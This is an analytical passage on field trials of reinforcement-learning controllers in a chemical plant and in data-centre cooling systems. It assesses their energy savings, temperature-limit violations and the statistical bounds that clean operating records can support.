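The companies trained the program in a simulator of the plant. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then ran it on past operating data to see whether its control was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. Next, they ran it on live data to check whether the product would meet its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.

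Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, reports a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. According to Sakura, engineers trained the program further if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted.

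At one recommendation every 15 minutes, the program would make about 17,500 in six months. The article does not report how many of these operators rejected. The rejected recommendations would be especially useful evidence, because they show what the program would have done without an operator checking it.

The program took direct control on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days, or 840 hours. Rule-based limits restricted its commands, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off. Sakura reported no manual takeovers and no product outside its specification.

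During those 35 days, operators repeatedly phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the program. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the colleague explains that the operators were nervous because the program moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The interview does not include the colleague's answers. A run without takeovers is good evidence if operators felt free to stop the program, but weaker evidence if someone persuaded them to wait.

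The plant adopted the program for regular use after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the program kept working as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the year, and that it maintained the liquid level with 40% less steam than operators had previously used under manual control. Because the baseline is earlier operation, differences in weather or feedstock may account for part of the saving.

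Yokogawa's accounts leave some doubt about which version of the program produced this record. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The later interview article reports that a new version, with higher stability, began running in April 2022 after a shutdown. Both statements can be true, for example if the old model still worked but the engineers improved it anyway. In that case, the 35-day trial tested one version, and most of the later experience comes from another.

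By 2026 the program had been in routine use for more than four years and, according to Sakura, had caused no model-related problems. Staff had also been working on a new version that would hold the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%. They could return to the existing model if the new one failed, but the new one would still need its own tests.

Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm at Fadhili, a gas plant run by the Saudi oil company Aramco, to control a unit that uses amine to remove acidic gases from natural gas. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* describes a similar sequence of simulator training, evaluation, and then connection to the plant's existing safety functions. The companies extended the program's control in three phases. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial reductions of 10 to 15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in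 electricity use, with a detailed evaluation still under way.

### Screening commands in a digital twin

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, from April 2026, proposes testing every command during live operation in a digital twin, a simulation continually updated with the plant's sensor readings. Several learned controllers each propose a command, and the twin predicts the results. If a command would break a limit, the program replaces it with the nearest one that would not. The program then picks the best command, which an expert can review before the plant carries it out.

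This resembles BCOOLER's filter, with a detailed simulation in place of the neural networks, and it too fails when the prediction is wrong.

The researchers built a digital twin of a real data centre and compared learned controllers with conventional rules. The best controller used 4.09% less power and kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27°C throughout. A version that adjusted only the air handlers saved 3.08%. All these results come from the twin, and the paper reports no trial in the data centre itself.

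The researchers used the twin to train the controllers, discard those that performed badly, and measure the rest. An error in the twin that makes a controller look better than it is could therefore affect all three steps.

The twin's average error against the building's records was 1.86% for the cooling plant's total power and 0.97% for the temperature of the air returning from the servers. However, the best controller used colder chilled water and less airflow than the conventional rules, and the twin may be less accurate under those conditions. The paper gives no error for the temperature of the air entering the servers, which is the one that has a limit. A model can predict the average return temperature well and still miss a hot spot at one rack.

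Engineers could reduce this dependence by training the controllers in one simulation and screening them in another that a different team built. Even an imperfect simulation is useful for tests that would be too risky on the plant, such as tripping a chiller hundreds of times in different weather.

### Four field studies of cooling

BCOOLER and Google's 2018 controller ran for months on working cooling systems. So did a controller for the airflow into data centres at Meta, and one that Zhan, Zhu and colleagues tested in two server rooms in China (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

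| Study | Duration | Comparison | Reported saving | Record on sensor limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues (BCOOLER) | Three months at each of two sites | Rule-based controller on alternate days | 9% and 13% of the chiller plant's energy | Violation rates comparable to the rule-based controller's |
| Gamble and Gao (Google) | Nine months, several data centres | Performance before AI control | 12% at first, later about 30%, in energy per ton of cooling | No figures |
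| Meta | Pilot from 2021, one region | The building system's original airflow setpoint | 20% of supply-fan energy and 4% of water | Temperatures "never went out of spec" |
| Zhan and colleagues | Over 2,000 hours during 2024, two rooms | Existing PID control at similar server loads | 14 to 21% of air-side cooling energy, relative to server energy | No violations |

The percentage savings can't be used to rank the controllers, because they refer to different equipment. In one of Zhan and colleagues' rooms, the servers used about 578 kW, and the power used by the air-cooling units fell from 24 kW to about 20 kW. A saving of about 20% there is between 4 and 5 kW, and it does not include the chillers.

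BCOOLER's trials had the best design for measuring savings. One site was a university, and the other combined a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Luo and colleagues switched controllers every day, so both controllers ran under similar weather and demand. They then grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers only within each group, and weighted each result by the time spent in that group.

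The weighting makes the result depend on the season. If a controller saves 15% in mild hours and 5% in hot ones, it saves 12% overall when 70% of the hours are mild, but 8% when only 30% are. BCOOLER saved less at high temperatures and loads, and its trials took place between the hottest and coldest parts of the year. However, the engineers had improved the rule-based controllers before the trials, so BCOOLER might save more at a typical plant.

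The violation record is less informative than the energy comparison. Luo and colleagues show how often each controller met each observation constraint, averaged over one of the experiments. This average does not distinguish many brief violations from one long one, or a reading 0.1°F over its limit from one 5°F over.

BCOOLER's automatic switch-off also makes the violations harder to count. Suppose BCOOLER lets the supply water reach 46.5°F, and the rule-based controller then takes 40 minutes to cool it to 45°F. Those 40 minutes could count against the rule-based controller, or against neither if the analysis leaves out the period after a handover. Luo and colleagues do not explain how they treated such periods or report how often BCOOLER was switched off. A fair comparison would assign each violation to the controller whose commands led to it.

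Google's figures come from a weaker comparison. Gamble and Gao compared performance under the controller with performance before AI control, so changes in equipment, server load or weather could have contributed to the 30%. If Google later widened the controller's deliberately narrow operating range, data from the earlier months would provide little evidence about the newly permitted commands.

Meta's controller, trained in a physics-based simulator, chose only the setpoint for the airflow into the building. If fan power grows with the cube of the airflow, a 20% energy saving requires only about 7% less air. The permitted temperature range was wide, from 65 to 85°F. Meta supports its statement about temperatures with a chart but does not report the hours or number of readings needed to calculate a violation rate.

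### How Zhan and colleagues handled temperature limits

The controller in the Chinese data centre adjusted the fan speed and water valve of each air-cooling unit, up to 22 commands in all. It learned from 15 to 20 months of records, without a simulator. The cold aisles, from which the servers draw their cooling air, had to stay at or below 25°C.

This limit entered the reward as a penalty. For each temperature sensor in the cold aisles, the program lost an amount proportional to:

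ln(1 + e^(T − 25))

Here T is the temperature in °C, and the formula gives a penalty of 0.05 at 22°C, 0.31 at 24°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 1.31 at 26°C. Because the penalty begins below the limit and grows smoothly through it, a large enough energy saving could still outweigh the penalty. The reward also included penalties for fan speed, valve opening and warm air leaving the cooling units.

The penalty was one of several safeguards. Training discouraged commands that differed greatly from those in the records. The team tested candidate models offline and inspected their commands before any of them controlled the equipment. In operation, software removed faulty sensor data and averaged each new command with the previous four.

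That averaging prevents sudden changes but also slows the response to an emergency. Suppose the program has been requesting a fan speed of 50% and then requests 80% because the room is warming. The fan receives 56% at first, then 62, 68 and 74%, and reaches 80% only after 20 minutes.

The data-centre operator initially let the program control four units in each room, then six, and finally all 10 or 11. The other units stayed under PID control. This was a sensible precaution, but those units could compensate for the program's mistakes, so a clean record with four units is little evidence of how well the program would control a whole room. The main comparison includes only about 79 hours with every unit under learned control, 24 in one room and 55 in the other.

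The largest saving, 21%, comes from comparing 24 hours in November with about 14 daytime hours under PID control in May. Zhan and colleagues also compared the periods just before and after the program took over all the units. Server load and incoming water temperature were stable, and efficiency clearly improved. The saving is therefore probably real, although its exact size is less certain.

In a longer test, the learned controller ran four units for 14 days and the PID controllers ran them for the next 14. The learned controller saved energy. Both kept the cold aisles below the 25°C limit, so the test can't show whether the learned controller was safer than PID control.

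Zhan and colleagues ran riskier comparisons on a small testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They lowered the temperature limit to 22°C and ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads. Their method had no violations, while two other learning methods, CCA and CQL, used less energy but exceeded the limit. CCA was at a disadvantage because it normally learns by interacting with a simulator, but the team had to train it on records.

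The team also tested the temperature penalty at 5 and 10 times its original weight. The temperature stayed within its limit at all three settings, and energy use changed little and in no consistent direction. They did not test the controller without the penalty, so the tests do not show how much it contributed. In an appendix, they acknowledge that penalties may be insufficient "under certain special conditions" and propose building the constraints into the learning method more directly.

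### What 2,000 clean hours show

A simple calculation gives the highest violation rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record. Suppose violations occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is:

P(no violations) = e^(−λT)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

For 2,000 hours without a violation, the bound is about 0.0015 violations an hour, or 13 a year. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero. A controller that averaged 13 violations a year would have a 5% chance of completing 2,000 hours without one. The chance would be about 40% at four violations a year and about 80% at one.

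| Clean hours | Roughly equivalent to | Upper bound per hour | Upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | Whole-room control in Zhan and colleagues' main comparison | 0.038 | 330 |
| 840 | The 35-day run in Yokkaichi | 0.0036 | 31 |
| 2,000 | All of Zhan and colleagues' experiments | 0.0015 | 13 |
| 35,000 | Four years of continuous operation | 0.000086 | 0.75 |
| 300,000 | 34 years of continuous operation | 0.00001 | 0.09 |

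To show that the rate is below 0.00001 an hour, or about one violation in 11 years, an operator would need about 300,000 hours without a violation. The Yokkaichi column may have run for up to 35,000 hours in four years, minus its shutdowns. However, "no model-related problems" is a looser standard than no violations of any limit, so the fourth row may not apply to the column.

A hundred similar plants could collect 300,000 operating hours in about four months. But those months might not include a heatwave, and if all the plants used the same software, one fault could affect many of them at once.

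It is unrealistic to assume that hours are independent in a cooling system, because violations tend to occur together. A hot afternoon might produce six hours of high readings, so it is better to apply the bound to separate incidents. Thirteen incidents a year, each lasting six hours, would total 78 hours above the limit.

The rate also varies with conditions. Suppose only 100 of the 2,000 hours were very hot. The bound for those hours is 3 ÷ 100, or 0.03 violations per hour. A summer with 200 such hours could have up to six violations, even though the trial had none. An engineer should therefore calculate a separate bound for each important condition, such as high load or one chiller out of service.

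Changes to the controller raise a similar problem. If engineers replace the model halfway through a 2,000-hour trial, the new version has only 1,000 hours without a violation, and its bound is 26 violations a year. Judging each version only on its own hours would be impractical for BCOOLER, which was retrained daily, because no version would have more than 24. Its operators would have to argue that the training and testing procedure stayed the same, and treat the record as evidence about that procedure.

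### Violations and dangerous failures

Exceeding a threshold is not necessarily dangerous. Air at 26°C would break the limit in Zhan and colleagues' server rooms, but not in the data centre that *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* modelled, where the limit was 27°C, or at Meta, whose range extends to about 29°C. Operators often set limits well below the temperature that would damage equipment, so that they have time to respond.

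A dangerous failure can also occur without a recorded violation, for instance if a sensor is stuck or a hot spot forms between sensors. In a chiller plant, an interlock may stop a machine before the supply water becomes too warm. The temperature record would then show no violation, even though the controller had made the plant rely on its last layer of protection.

To estimate the rate of dangerous failures from the violation rate, an engineer also needs at least the fraction of violations that would damage equipment without an interlock and the probability that the interlock fails when needed. If a plant has 13 violations a year, one in 100 would cause damage without the interlock, and the interlock fails once in every 100 times it is needed, damage would occur about once in 770 years. If one violation in five were that serious, damage would occur about once in 38 years. None of the four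 field studies estimates the fraction of violations that are this serious.

For both controllers, a useful record would give the number of hours in charge, the size and duration of each violation, and the number of interlock trips, automatic handovers and manual takeovers. Counting near misses (readings within 0.5°F of a limit) would also help, because they are more common than violations and can reveal a difference between the controllers sooner.

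### Missing evidence

Most studies of these controllers have not tested them on a working plant. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a September 2026 review, examined 28 studies of control methods. Eighteen used only simulation, and five used physical hardware or a production facility. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the counts are approximate.

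The field results come mainly from organisations with an interest in success. Google, Meta and Yokogawa reported on their own systems, and Trane employees helped write the BCOOLER paper. A data-centre company helped fund Zhan and colleagues' work and supplied some of its authors, and the project page advertises jobs at a start-up that the research team is building. These interests do not make the figures false, and Luo and colleagues describe many of their own difficulties. But companies have less reason to publish a trial that they stopped after a bad week. If ten companies each ran a 2,000-hour trial and only those without violations published, the published record would show no violations, whatever the true rate was.

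Short trials are also unlikely to include rare faults. Suppose a plant loses a chiller once a year on average. In a three-month trial with alternating days, the learned controller runs the plant for about 45 days, so the chance of at least one chiller loss during that time is about 12%. Zhan and colleagues did test a sudden change in server load, and their controller adapted faster than PID control. That test is useful, but it does not show what happens when cooling equipment fails. To test that, engineers could deliberately stop a machine at low load, with a spare running and staff ready to intervene.

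None of the field studies here measured the effect of its constraint method by running the same controller with and without it. Luo and colleagues did not have time for such comparisons, so it is unclear how much of BCOOLER's record was due to its prediction filter rather than its hand-written chiller rule, the plant's own checks or spare cooling capacity.

A trial could compare two margins without removing the filter, for example by alternating days with α at 1 and at 2. Suppose the larger margin cuts violations from one a day to one every two days. The trial would need about 47 days at each setting, or roughly three months in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If violations fell from one a month to one every two months, the same test would take nearly eight years.

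A testbed is more practical for studying rare violations, because engineers can tighten the limits and cause faults deliberately. In Zhan and colleagues' 22-server room, for example, they could compare the same learned controller with a penalty, with a prediction filter, and with no temperature constraint.
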